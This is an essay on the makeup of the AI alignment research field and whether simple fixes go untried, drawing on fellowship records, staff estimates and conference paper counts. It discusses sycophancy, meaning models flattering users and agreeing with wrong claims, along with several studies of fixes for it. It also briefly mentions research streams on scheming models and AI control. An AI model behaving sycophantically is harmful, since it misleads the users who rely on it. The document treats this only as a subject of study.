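# Who does AI alignment research, and whether its mix of experience and disciplines leaves simple fixes untried

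## What it means for a simple fix to go unexamined

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers subjects such as policy and misuse. People often say that many alignment researchers arrived recently through short funded placements, that most came from machine learning or from one online community, and that few know much control theory, economics or psychology. Some who accept this description suspect that the field has overlooked easy fixes for known faults. The usual reply is that if such a fix worked, someone would already have done it.

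### When silence counts as evidence

In an old joke about this reasoning, two economists see a twenty-dollar bill on the pavement, and one says it can't be there because somebody would have picked it up. Econlib retells the joke and finds some wisdom in it, since a person who sees something valuable in plain view that everyone else has missed should at least look twice. *If it were easy …* (2016), a short blog post, is more skeptical of the reasoning and points out that every easy thing had a first person to do it. Sometimes nobody has had the nerve to try, sometimes a thing has only just become easy, and sometimes it is easy for one person and hard for most others. The last two possibilities are quite relevant to AI, where the systems change from month to month and what looks easy depends a good deal on what a person has studied.

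Concluding that something hasn't happened because one hasn't heard about it is sometimes sound and sometimes not, and philosophers have tried to work out when it is. Sandy Goldberg gives an example of each in a column for the Illinois Times. Someone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower collapsed can safely conclude that it is still standing. A friend of Goldberg's who had not heard about the fall in extreme world poverty wrongly concluded that there had been no fall, because the news had hardly covered it. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, build on Goldberg's longer account, which has five conditions: there must be a source to rely on, it must cover the matter reliably, it must have had enough time to report, it must not have reported the event, and a report would have reached the listener.

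Bayes' rule puts this in one line. Let *m* be the probability that a working fix, if one existed, would have stayed out of public view until now. Assume also that nobody reports a fix that does not work. Then

odds that a fix exists, given silence = *m* × odds that a fix exists, before considering the silence.

Silence is nearly conclusive when *m* is close to zero, as with the Eiffel Tower, and is almost no evidence when *m* is close to one. Scientists use a similar argument when they grow more confident in a theory because nobody has found an alternative to it. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2013) examines when that confidence is justified. The version of the argument in *Assessing Scientific Theories* (Hartmann, 2016) depends on a search having been made, because its premises include that the scientific community has put a lot of effort into finding an alternative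 and still has none.

In a research field, *m* is small only if enough people look for long enough and in different places. They also need a reason to test the ideas they find, and they have to publish the results, including failures, because otherwise an outsider cannot tell an idea that failed from one that nobody tried.

Experience and training bear mainly on whether people look in different places. Ten researchers who would each overlook an idea for a separate reason will probably not all overlook it. If they would all overlook it for the same reason, then for that idea the ten are no better than one. That common reason is a shared blind spot: a belief, or a gap in training, that makes the members of a group miss the same thing together. (Formal models of group search make the point more exactly.)

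In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, johnswentworth (2022), an alignment researcher who has mentored newcomers, responds to people who wanted to fund almost everyone willing to try alignment research. They expected this to produce many independent bets, but in his experience newcomers arrive with the same ideas. Those from machine learning mostly propose training one AI to help align another, while those with a more theoretical bent tend to reinvent schemes in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. He calls all this subjective and tentative. One commenter, evhub, objected that the ideas are not bad and that each is a whole research topic, but this doesn't address the concern that newcomers share them. If a person's training predicts their first idea, a hundred people with the same training will start with far fewer than a hundred different ideas.

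### Experience, and two ways of counting it

"Inexperienced" can mean having a short field tenure, the number of years a person has worked on AI safety, or a low career age, the number of years since a person began research or professional work of any kind. A control engineer who joined an alignment team a few months ago after twenty years working on autopilots has a short field tenure but a career age of two decades. She probably doesn't know which ideas her new colleagues have already tried, but she may know some that they haven't. An early-career entrant, who is low on both measures, has neither advantage. A field could therefore have short tenures throughout and still draw on a great deal of outside knowledge, which tenure figures alone would not show.

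Two more terms describe where alignment researchers come from. A fellowship programme, such as MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program, funds newcomers to do research under a mentor for some months. The rationalist community is the network around the forum LessWrong. It took up the risks of AI early, and it overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

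### How simple is simple

A simple fix here means a remedy for a known AI failure that a person can state in a paragraph and test in weeks with existing tools. The definition excludes ambitious plans for controlling a future superintelligence.

Some simple fixes change only the text that goes into a model, while others change the model itself, usually in post-training. This is the further training that developers use to shape a language model's behaviour after its initial training on a large body of text. Much of it rewards the kinds of answer that people rate highly, which is one suspected cause of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

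Researchers usually test a fix on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They can use it to compare different models, or one model with and without the fix. A poor benchmark can make a useless fix look good or a useful one look harmful.

Sycophancy already has simple fixes of both sorts. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes a training fix. The researchers first showed that models would agree with plainly wrong sums that a user endorsed, even when the models could identify the sums as wrong. They then trained the models on artificial examples designed to counter this, and the models followed users' wrong opinions less. The fix worked best after the researchers had filtered out examples containing claims that the model could not evaluate on its own.

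A more recent fix involves no training. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, noticed that models flatter people who make statements much more than people who ask questions (*Ask Don't Tell*, 2026). So they gave the model a short instruction to rephrase the user's message as a question, if it wasn't one already, and then answer it. For example, "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta" becomes "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" On GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, this reduced sycophancy more than a plain instruction to answer without being sycophantic. The fix worked best when a separate model reworded the message and passed on only the question.

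The whole remedy fits in three lines, but the result calls for caution. The test used single artificial messages, and two of the three models tested also did the grading. The questions were matters of opinion with no right answer, so the experiment does not show that rewording stops a model from agreeing with something false.

### One remedy, four explanations for its absence

The next step uses an invented fix, called the sealed answer, because its history can be whatever the argument needs. A user tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, and wants help explaining this to a class. A program removes the user's opinion, asks the model only whether the Wall is visible from the Moon, and stores the reply. The model then gets the full message, with an instruction to keep to the stored answer unless the user has offered a fact or an argument, which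 the new reply must name.

That is the whole proposal, and a competent programmer could try it on several models in two weeks. Suppose an outsider searches the literature and finds nothing on it.

A simple fix may go unexamined because nobody has thought of it. The sealed answer, for example, resembles a practice on some committees, where members write down their scores before they hear anyone else's. A psychologist who studies group judgement might quickly think of applying this practice to chatbots. A field whose members had never come across it could miss the idea for years, and hiring more people with the same background would not help much.

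Perhaps many people thought of the fix but nobody tested it. *If you can think of a clever solution in a few hours*, an essay on jnd.org, advises assuming that others have already had the idea and finding out why it hasn't appeared. One possible reason is that someone raised a plausible objection in conversation and everyone moved on without testing it. For example, someone might have said that the model will just make up an argument on the user's behalf and drop the stored answer.

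Commenters under johnswentworth's post disagreed about how often such things happen. moridinamael worried that researchers drop ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, which is a much weaker objection than that they are guaranteed to fail. Radford Neal suggested that a newcomer who hears a dismissal from a mentor in person will find it harder to question than one who reads it in a paper. johnswentworth replied that nobody can prove much either way in such a young field, and that most people should skip ideas that look unlikely to work, leaving perhaps one or two people to look closer. He also thought that a single counterexample often represents a broad class of failures. Leaving unlikely ideas to one or two people is reasonable for ambitious schemes that would take years to try, but it is a poor policy for the sealed answer, because a trial would take two weeks and settle more than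 the conversation did.

Incentives can also leave a fix unexamined, even when nobody objects to it. *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a blog post about a book on when to trust experts, makes the general point that an outsider's criticism is more believable where insiders have bad incentives, since many of them may agree with it but be unable to act. A researcher who expects the sealed answer to help a little, but who needs an impressive paper by spring, has a good reason to work on something else.

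Someone may also have tested the fix without publishing the result. An engineer at an AI company might have briefly tried the sealed answer, then dropped it because of the cost of making two model calls for every reply. Or it may have worked and been running inside a product ever since. In either case the fix has been examined, but someone searching published papers cannot tell this from the case in which nobody thought of it. All evidence from publications has this limitation.

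Finally, someone may have tested the fix and rejected it for good reason. Suppose the stored answer is wrong, and the user says only that it looks off and asks the model to check again. Because the user has given no argument, the rule makes the model keep its mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports a trade-off of this kind. When models could not finish their reasoning, caving in to a user and correcting a real error behaved like one tendency to change the answer, and suppressing either suppressed the other. When the models had room to reason, the two behaved as separate tendencies, and self-correction was the larger effect. A trial of the sealed answer might therefore give different results depending on whether the models' replies were cut short.

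It is hard to establish that a simple fix has gone unused "for good reason". Even the most obvious remedy for sycophancy, telling the model not to be sycophantic, has had mixed results. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how much more often a model takes a given side when the user leans towards that side than when the user leans away from it, with the rest of the message unchanged. The plain instruction helped some models, made little difference to others and made some worse. It helped least where the user sounded most certain, which is where sycophancy was strongest. *Beacon* (2025) found that instructions of this kind mostly failed, and in many cases made the models less accurate. Yet in the experiments of Dubois and colleagues, a similar instruction did reduce sycophancy, though by less than rewording did.

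Reply length may explain some of the disagreement. Bhalla and Gligorić allowed the model a single token, about one word, while Dubois and colleagues asked for a couple of paragraphs. Reply length also complicates the case for the remedy that Bhalla and Gligorić prefer, in which the model works through what it would answer if the user had leaned the other way. That remedy brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, although it pushed Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to lean against the user, further in that direction. But it also let the model write out several steps before its final answer, which the plain instruction did not, so some of the improvement may come from the longer reply. The one-word test was therefore not enough to rule out simply telling the model to stop being sycophantic.

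A fix is unexamined if nobody has thought of it, or if people have thought of it but nobody has tested it. A different mix of people would help most directly with the first kind. It might also help a little with the second, since someone with different training may see a flaw in the objection that kept others from testing the idea. It would do nothing about unpublished results, and fixes that were rejected for good reason don't need to be revisited.

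### Four claims inside one complaint

The complaint that alignment research misses simple fixes because of who does it contains four separate claims:

1. Alignment researchers are mostly junior, and their training covers a narrow range of disciplines.
2. The ideas that they try are narrow as well.
3. The ideas are narrow because the researchers are junior and similarly trained.
4. The ideas that go untried include simple fixes that would work.

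No item on this list guarantees the next. A young field could still try a wide range of things if its members read widely or if people from outside the field chose its projects. Its ideas could be narrow mostly because everyone works on the same few models, applies to the same funders and reports results on the same benchmarks, and not because of the researchers' training. In that case, a hundred new psychologists might soon be writing the same papers as everyone else. And the ideas a narrow field leaves untried might all be ones that would fail.

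Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can test the claim about experience and training with records of who works in the field, and the claim about ideas with counts of what those people publish, though the counts miss unpublished work. Testing the causal claim requires comparing groups that differ in makeup and in little else. The best evidence for the claim about missed fixes would be a fix that works and that people could have tested years earlier with the tools they had, but didn't. Such cases can be identified only after someone finds the fix, so a list of them will always leave out fixes that nobody has found yet.

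## What programme records show about experience and training

Alignment researchers have no professional register, so they have to be counted by hand. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, lists 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety work and estimates their combined staff at 604 full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one). The author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and research output.

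Some of the guesses are probably low. For example, the list has 30 people at Google DeepMind, but a commenter thought the safety team there already had more than 40. The list also leaves out people who work on safety part of the time at other institutions, although many safety papers come from outside the dedicated organisations. On the other hand, it counts 20 people at MATS, whose staff mostly run a training programme. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on hiring in the field, had no reliable total for 2026 to cite.

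### From head counts to field tenure

Two head counts from different years are enough to say something about field tenure. Suppose that nobody has left the field in the past *t* years. Everyone who worked in it then still does, and everyone else has arrived since. Writing *N* for the number of people in the field,

share with under *t* years of field tenure = 1 − *N*(*t* years ago) / *N*(now).

If the field has doubled in three years, at least half of its members have been in it for less than three years. The share is above half if any earlier members left, because more newcomers were then needed to reach today's total.

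The same author had estimated 300 technical staff in 2022. If all 300 were still among the 604, newcomers would make up 50% of the total. If a tenth of the 2022 staff had left each year, about 219 would remain, and the newcomer share would be 64%.

The estimate of 300 people looks too low. When the author redid the work in 2025, the estimates for earlier years rose, and the organisations on the new list that already existed by 2022 account for 386 people. Using 386 instead of 300 lowers the newcomer share to 36%.

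The figures rose partly because the author had found more organisations, including some that had existed for years. That is a good reason to prefer the new list. But the author also began assuming that every organisation had always been its current size, which puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. One commenter who remembered the field in 2015 would have guessed that it had at most 30 people then. The new method gives about 50, which the author agreed was too high.

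Another commenter noticed that the revisions always went upwards, as if the author kept discovering people who had already been working for years, and so suggested that the current total might also be too low, with the true figure 50 to 100% higher. Delays in noticing people hide newcomers more than veterans, which makes the field look more experienced than it is. Assuming that the field's size is constant has the same effect. The 36% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, while the 50% may be too high because it compares an incomplete old list with a more complete new one. These figures suggest that between a third and a half of the technical staff in 2025 had been in the field for under three years, and somewhat more after allowing for departures.

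That is a young field by tenure, but the calculation says nothing at all about career age.

### Ages and degrees at MATS

Measuring career age requires records of individual people, which fellowship programmes collect. MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Fewer than half replied. Of the 72 who did, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. In the next cohort, in winter 2023–24, 10% of the 63 fellows had a PhD and 48% were still studying for a degree.

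Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, gave newer figures in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The median fellow is 27. About 15% have a PhD and 20% have no bachelor's degree, most of them because they are still undergraduates. The youngest are 18, the minimum age, and the oldest in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. Some alumni may have finished a doctorate between leaving MATS and answering the alumni survey, so the survey's higher PhD share of 20% does not necessarily mean that fellows are becoming less qualified.

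Someone who left university at 22 and has worked ever since has a career age of about five at 27, so the typical MATS fellow is early in their career. The claim that the field is junior is therefore well supported for fellows. Most respondents to AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers were also under 30.

An unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process (2026) covers five cohorts of applications and mentors' ratings of the fellows they supervised. It seems to draw on MATS's internal data, but it names no author or publisher, so its figures deserve less weight than those MATS has published under its own name. One part, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), reports that completed applications rose from 878 for the winter of 2024–25 to 2,210 for the summer of 2026. That growth is probably real, since Kidd separately described growth of 1.4 to 1.7 times a year. The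 share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% over the four cohorts before summer 2026, and the table then gives 8% for summer 2026. The percentages in that last column add up to only 75, so many doctorates may be missing and the drop is not reliable. The commentary under the table also describes the doctoral share as shrinking modestly, which doesn't fit the other four columns.

It is unclear how closely MATS fellows resemble the field as a whole. MATS had 446 alumni by January 2026, and Kidd said that 80% had gone on to work permanently in AI safety. That would be about 357 people, which is large compared with a technical field of roughly 600. But some of them work on policy, and others are independent researchers who would not appear on a list of organisations, so dividing one number by the other would not give the alumni's share of the field.

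*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, three to four times the estimated technical staff of 2025. Most of these graduates can't be joining the field full time, or it would be growing far faster than the 21% a year in the 2025 estimate. Some fellowships are short or remote, and a person can complete more than one. Many programmes accept under 3% of applicants. Kidd put the rate for MATS at about 7% of those who completed the application, and he recalled about 2% for the Anthropic Fellows Program.

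Employers tend to hire the more experienced graduates. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and many said they hire only people who need little supervision, which usually means senior researchers. At the large AI companies, the people who put safety measures into products are mostly software engineers with years of industry experience, recruited from existing staff. They have to reduce one fault without making the model worse at coding, accuracy or following instructions, so they have a lot of influence over whether a simple fix reaches users. Fellowship records do not include these engineers. The records are good evidence about who is entering the field, but weaker evidence about who already works in it.

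### Who chooses what a fellow works on

Junior researchers at MATS mostly choose among projects that other people have proposed, so a field made up mostly of junior researchers would not necessarily try their ideas.

MATS starts choosing its mentors well before any fellow applies. It reports that 87 people asked to be mentors for the winter of 2024–25. To rate them, staff listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and ended up with 12, from safety non-profits, AI companies, policy institutes and funders. The advisors scored the candidates from 1 to 10, mostly in research areas they knew. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more. It also took some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisors were biased as a group.

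These ratings visibly changed the mix of subjects. MATS accepted 7 of the 24 applicants who worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 11 of the 18 who worked on oversight and control, which is about supervising models and limiting the harm they can do. Part of this difference was deliberate, because MATS had already planned to reduce the share of interpretability, which had dominated an earlier cohort. A dozen advisors and a small staff had settled most of the research agenda before the fellows arrived.

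Each mentor or group of mentors then offers a stream, a set of related projects within one research agenda. Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or theory, and later apply to particular streams. According to *Stream–applicant matching* (2026), another part of the unsigned analysis, 108 people accepted offers for the summer of 2026. Of these, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three. Applicants therefore have some say over which of the available research areas they work in.

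The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. How a fellow gets a project during that time varies a good deal between streams, as the descriptions that MATS published for autumn 2026 show:

- In the Anthropic stream, mentors present project ideas at the start, and fellows may present their own. Fellows have about a week to try projects out before they list their preferences. In the second week they receive a project, and the person who proposed it becomes the main mentor and the main decision-maker at key points.
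- In a stream on scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, the mentors set the overall direction.
- In a stream on benchmarks for cyber defence, the mentors assign the direction and leave the fellow a lot of freedom over how to carry it out.
- At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, mentor and fellow settle on a project together, with the centre's research goals as one of the criteria.
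- In one biosecurity stream, fellows can define their own project, including one that the mentor has never considered, provided the mentor agrees that it is useful and feasible.

Fellows usually submit a research plan midway and present their results at the end. They can then apply for a 6- to 12-month extension, during which they work more independently. Kidd said about three quarters of fellows go on to an extension.

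A fellow with a psychology degree might think of the sealed answer, the invented remedy for flattery in which a chatbot stores its reply to a question before it sees the user's opinion. In the Anthropic stream, the fellow could propose it in the first week and would have several days to try it. In a stream where the mentors assign the direction, the fellow would have to persuade a mentor or work on it in the evenings. Money for computing would not be the obstacle, since fellows had a budget of $12,000 each at the time of Kidd's interview, and he said that most spend much less. But they have to submit a proposal explaining what the money is for, so even a cheap test needs someone's approval.

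johnswentworth worried in a post that newcomers all start with the same few ideas. This matters less for young fellows in a programme like MATS than for people working alone, because mentors supply most of the starting points. If the projects are narrow, the more likely cause is that the mentors and the advisors who rated them are similar. Replacing half the fellows with economists while keeping the mentors would probably change how fellows carry out projects more than which ones they work on.

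Youth can still matter if it means a fellow has read less widely. Kidd said that MATS does not select much for breadth of knowledge, mainly because mentors don't ask for it, and he thought this might be a weakness. A fellow who knows one area of the literature well may not be able to tell whether anyone has tested a simple idea from another, so taking the project on offer is safer.

### Too few people to supervise

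Most of the people MATS interviewed in late 2025 said there are plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people who can supervise them well. An organisation with money to hire may still be unable to grow, because each senior researcher can guide only a few people before quality suffers. Organisations therefore prefer candidates who already work independently. A recommendation from someone they trust who has worked directly with the candidate counts most, ahead of degrees, interviews and even publications.

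*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion, but it is not really independent evidence. Its author had been around the field for four months and relied heavily on material from MATS, as the paper acknowledges. MATS also has an interest in the subject because it asks donors to fund training. Still, a training programme gains little by reporting that there are more junior people than employers can absorb, so there is no obvious reason to distrust the main finding.

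Many people want to be mentors. The 87 who applied to mentor at MATS in winter 2024–25 asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take 80. For the following summer, 115 people applied to mentor. This astonished one reader, who had assumed that busy senior researchers would be hard to recruit.

The most likely explanation is that supervising a fellow for ten weeks is a smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. A mentor gets help with a project while MATS provides the office and the staff who keep the work moving, whereas an employer has to provide both itself. Advisors also did not rate every willing applicant as able enough to be accepted. The shortage seems to be worst after the fellowship, when a promising person needs a job and a manager.

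When supervisors are scarce, they have good reason to put junior researchers on existing agendas, where they know what a sensible result looks like. Employers also currently want mostly what MATS calls iterators, who quickly run experiments within an established line of research, rather than connectors, who start new ones. But a simple fix that takes two weeks to test needs very little supervision, so if such tests are rare, a shortage of senior time can't be the whole reason.

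Most of the technical organisations in these interviews expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over routine experiments. They also found that experienced engineers use AI coding tools better because they notice when the code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it. Kidd, however, thinks young people have an advantage with new tools because they use them constantly. Both could be right, since using a tool quickly and judging its output are separate skills. If cheap AI labour makes experiments easier to run, choosing what to test will matter more, and so will the background of the people who choose.

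### Degree subjects and prior fields

The records contain less information about disciplines. The MATS figures above give degree levels but not subjects, so they don't distinguish a doctorate in machine learning from one in psychology. MATS says its fellows include engineers at every level, undergraduates with research potential, doctoral students in relevant fields and policy staff, but it gives no numbers for these groups.

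Selection rules offer an indirect clue. For the empirical track in the summer of 2026, according to the unsigned analysis, a language model marked each application against set criteria and combined the marks as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

Relevance was 1 if the applicant's experience matched the streams they had applied to, 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it came from a distant one. Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical mark, and software engineering and mathematics made up the rest.

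If two applicants would each get 80 out of 100 on every component, the one with directly relevant experience scores 80 and the one from a distant field scores 64, because the research part drops from 40 points to 24. Even a perfect 100 for research skills would raise the second applicant's score only to 70. Roughly the top 600 applicants by this score went on to the next stage, so a 16-point gap could easily decide whether someone advanced. In practice, a control engineer would probably also lose points on machine learning engineering.

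The penalty makes sense if the aim is to find people who can contribute within twelve weeks. Whom it affects also depends on what the mentors offer. A control engineer would presumably count as directly relevant to a stream on control theory, but a mentor has to be running one. The range of disciplines among mentors therefore limits the range among fellows, even though nobody intends to exclude anyone.

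In the same analysis, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into three cohorts but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. Applicants who got in despite poor coding scores presumably had other strengths, which alone could hide a real benefit of coding skill. Still, the result suggests that MATS could admit more people with weaker coding and strong knowledge of something else without much loss. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight.

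Evidence on ties to the rationalist community is thinner. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, said his impression was that many MATS participants over the years had come out of the discussions around Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays helped found LessWrong. In the 2024 survey by MATS, a LessWrong post was the most common kind of publication among alumni, at 45%, but a newcomer with no earlier connection to the forum might post there simply because other alignment researchers will read it.

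Shared beliefs are easier to document than shared social ties, because some programmes select for them. MATS wants applicants who are committed to reducing catastrophic risk and who already know the main arguments about how AI could cause it. These criteria follow from the charity's purpose, but they make a psychologist who finds those arguments unconvincing less likely to apply or to get in, even though someone who knows a lot about flattery could work on sycophancy without holding any view about catastrophe.

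### Recruiting from elsewhere

MATS tries to widen its intake. Its call for winter 2027 welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they show strong reasoning and research potential, and describes them as talent that the usual routes might overlook (MATS, 2026). MATS has also moved to three cohorts a year, and its first autumn programme added a biosecurity track (MATS, 2026). That track brings in people with other training, but mostly to work on pathogens rather than on how models behave.

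Other programmes exist mainly to mix disciplines. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, looks for researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society and helps them apply what they know to AI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the source of the 604 estimate, lists only PIBBSS and a research group called ACS as "interdisciplinary". They have about five staff each, together under 2% of the total. That share doesn't measure how many people come from other disciplines, because it leaves out the fellows who pass through PIBBSS and any economist or psychologist who works at an AI company.

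Experienced people who come on their own find the move difficult. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in technology, policy, operations, law, consulting and communications. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. The sample is small, and few of those professions are the scientific disciplines at issue in the complaint about alignment research. But their difficulty fits with what employers told MATS, which is that they most value a recommendation from a trusted colleague in the field. Someone with 15 years in another profession usually has no such colleague to vouch for them.

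The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, invites proposals from fields such as economics, cognitive science and theoretical computer science. It pays for the research instead of retraining the researcher, so an economist with a grant can test an idea while staying in an economics department, without first winning a place in a stream that an alignment researcher designed.

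## What publication counts show about topics and collaboration

Counts of papers may include work by people who appear in no fellowship's records, such as an economist who publishes on an alignment problem from an economics department. These counts also show which topics researchers choose.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers three of the main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 up to ICML 2026 and put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; or truthfulness, reliability and explainability. It labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

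The post gives no error rate for these labels, and because only one paper in 24 is about safety, even a low rate could noticeably inflate the count. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of the other papers as safety, about 535 of the 2,328 would be errors. The rate must have been below 1% in 2019, when the model labelled only 0.3% of papers as safety, but it may have risen since, because borderline papers have probably become more common. Errors of this size are still much too small to explain the growth.

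The border also depends on what people mean by alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three aims: making a system reliably do what people ask of it, keeping it from making society worse, and preventing future systems from taking over. Work that stops a chatbot from inventing facts is alignment in the first sense, but some people who worry about takeover might object to it because it makes systems more capable. The conference count has a separate class for truthfulness, so its 2,328 safety papers could leave out a published simple fix for invented facts, or perhaps for sycophancy.

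### How concentrated the topics are

The same language model sorted the safety papers into 17 topics. Six of them contain almost nine tenths of the papers:

| Topic | What the papers study | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Training that makes a model behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Inputs designed to make a model fail | 298 | 13% |
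| Red-teaming | Deliberate attacks that look for faults | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers to misuse | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other topics | From dangerous capabilities (55) to AI welfare (2) | 267 | 11% |

The chance that two papers picked at random share a topic is the sum of the squared shares, which is about 0.164. If there were *n* topics of equal size, that chance would be 1/*n*. This gives a simple measure of concentration:

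effective number of topics = 1 / (sum of squared shares) = 1 / 0.164 ≈ 6.1.

The papers are therefore as concentrated as if they were spread evenly across six topics. Most fields probably have a few large topics and many small ones, so this is weak evidence that alignment research is unusually narrow. The effective number of topics also depends on how one divides them. Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards all concern attacks and defences, and treating them as one topic lowers the number to 4.2. Splitting interpretability by method would raise it.

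Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. About three quarters of the safety papers come from 2025 and 2026, so the totals mostly reflect recent work.

Topics can have few papers for different reasons. Multi-agent safety, the study of what happens when many AI systems interact, has 45 papers, or under 2%. It is one of the topics closest to economics, so the low count fits the suspicion that few economists take part but doesn't prove it. AI control, which is different from the engineering discipline of control theory, has only nine papers. Yet MATS accepted more mentors in oversight and control than in interpretability for winter 2024–25. The most likely explanation is that people who work on control publish elsewhere.

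### Most of the papers come from outside the safety organisations

These papers don't fit the picture of a field full of recent fellows. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also checks the papers' full texts against a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes, AI companies and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to something on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. The listed organisations publish more every year, but everyone else's output has grown faster.

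The check covered only the first page and part of the acknowledgements, so it misses some links. The post puts the missing affiliations at around 10%, which would raise the 2026 share to only 17%. A larger problem is that the check searches for organisations rather than tracing people's careers, so a former fellow who is now a doctoral student and no longer mentions the fellowship counts as an outsider.

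Even so, former fellows probably did not write most of the other 804 papers. MATS has only a few hundred alumni, and it led only 48 of the conference papers over the whole period, though that is more than any other organisation on the list. Fellowship records therefore probably leave out most of the people who write safety papers for these conferences.

This weakens the claim that alignment research is mostly the work of one small community. It is weaker evidence of a wider range of experience, since many of the outside authors may be doctoral students of about the same age as the fellows. It is hardly any evidence of a wider range of disciplines, because the count includes only papers that satisfied machine learning reviewers, so most of the outside authors presumably have machine learning training too. More people are looking for ideas than the fellowship records suggest, but they may have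 many of the same gaps in experience and training.

The two groups may not read each other's work either. *You should go to ML conferences*, a LessWrong post, guesses that these conferences contain perhaps two to three times as much practical safety work as people find by following the forum. If the guess is roughly right, someone who knows the field through LessWrong and says that nobody has tried a certain fix may not have seen most of the work in which someone could have tried it.

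### Safety and ethics researchers

AI ethics research deals mostly with present harms, such as biased hiring software, and draws more on the social sciences than safety research does. How often researchers from the two fields work together is therefore a rough measure of whether outside ideas reach safety researchers. It is rough because many people who publish on ethics are computer scientists.

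Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, and then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. Each paper received a score:

safety score = safety terms matched / all safety and ethics terms matched.

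A paper scoring 1 counts as pure safety, one scoring 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. Authors were labelled the same way, based on all their papers together.

The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, safety or ethics. This figure seems to leave out mixed authors, who were 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network, all of whom had at least two papers. The paper also reports that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with their own side. If there were 100 collaborations between the two sides, these percentages would imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 of 591 collaborations within one camp, or 83.1%, and the 591 includes none with mixed authors.

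The 83.1% therefore seems to describe only the authors who stick to one side, about half of the network. The divide among them is real, since random pairing would keep only about half of their collaborations within a side. It is harder to say how many of the mixed authors really work on both subjects, because the safety terms include "testing" and "validation", and a paper about fair lending could be counted as mixed for mentioning either word.

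Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety author to an ethics author. Their abstract says that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but they measured authors, not papers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost all of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, and would exist without any divide between safety and ethics.

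The distances between authors are also ambiguous. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect a safety author to an ethics author in 16.9% of such pairs. That is less than the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random, but more than the 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors.

People can also learn from another field's work without co-writing papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined what papers discuss and cite, using 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model rated, on two scales from 1 to 4, how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The study classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged because they scored below 3 on both scales.

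That standard is demanding, because a good paper on a narrow technical question would count as disengaged if it didn't discuss how safety relates to ethics. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked 272 of them by hand, and their agreement with the model was moderate at best until they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own judgements.

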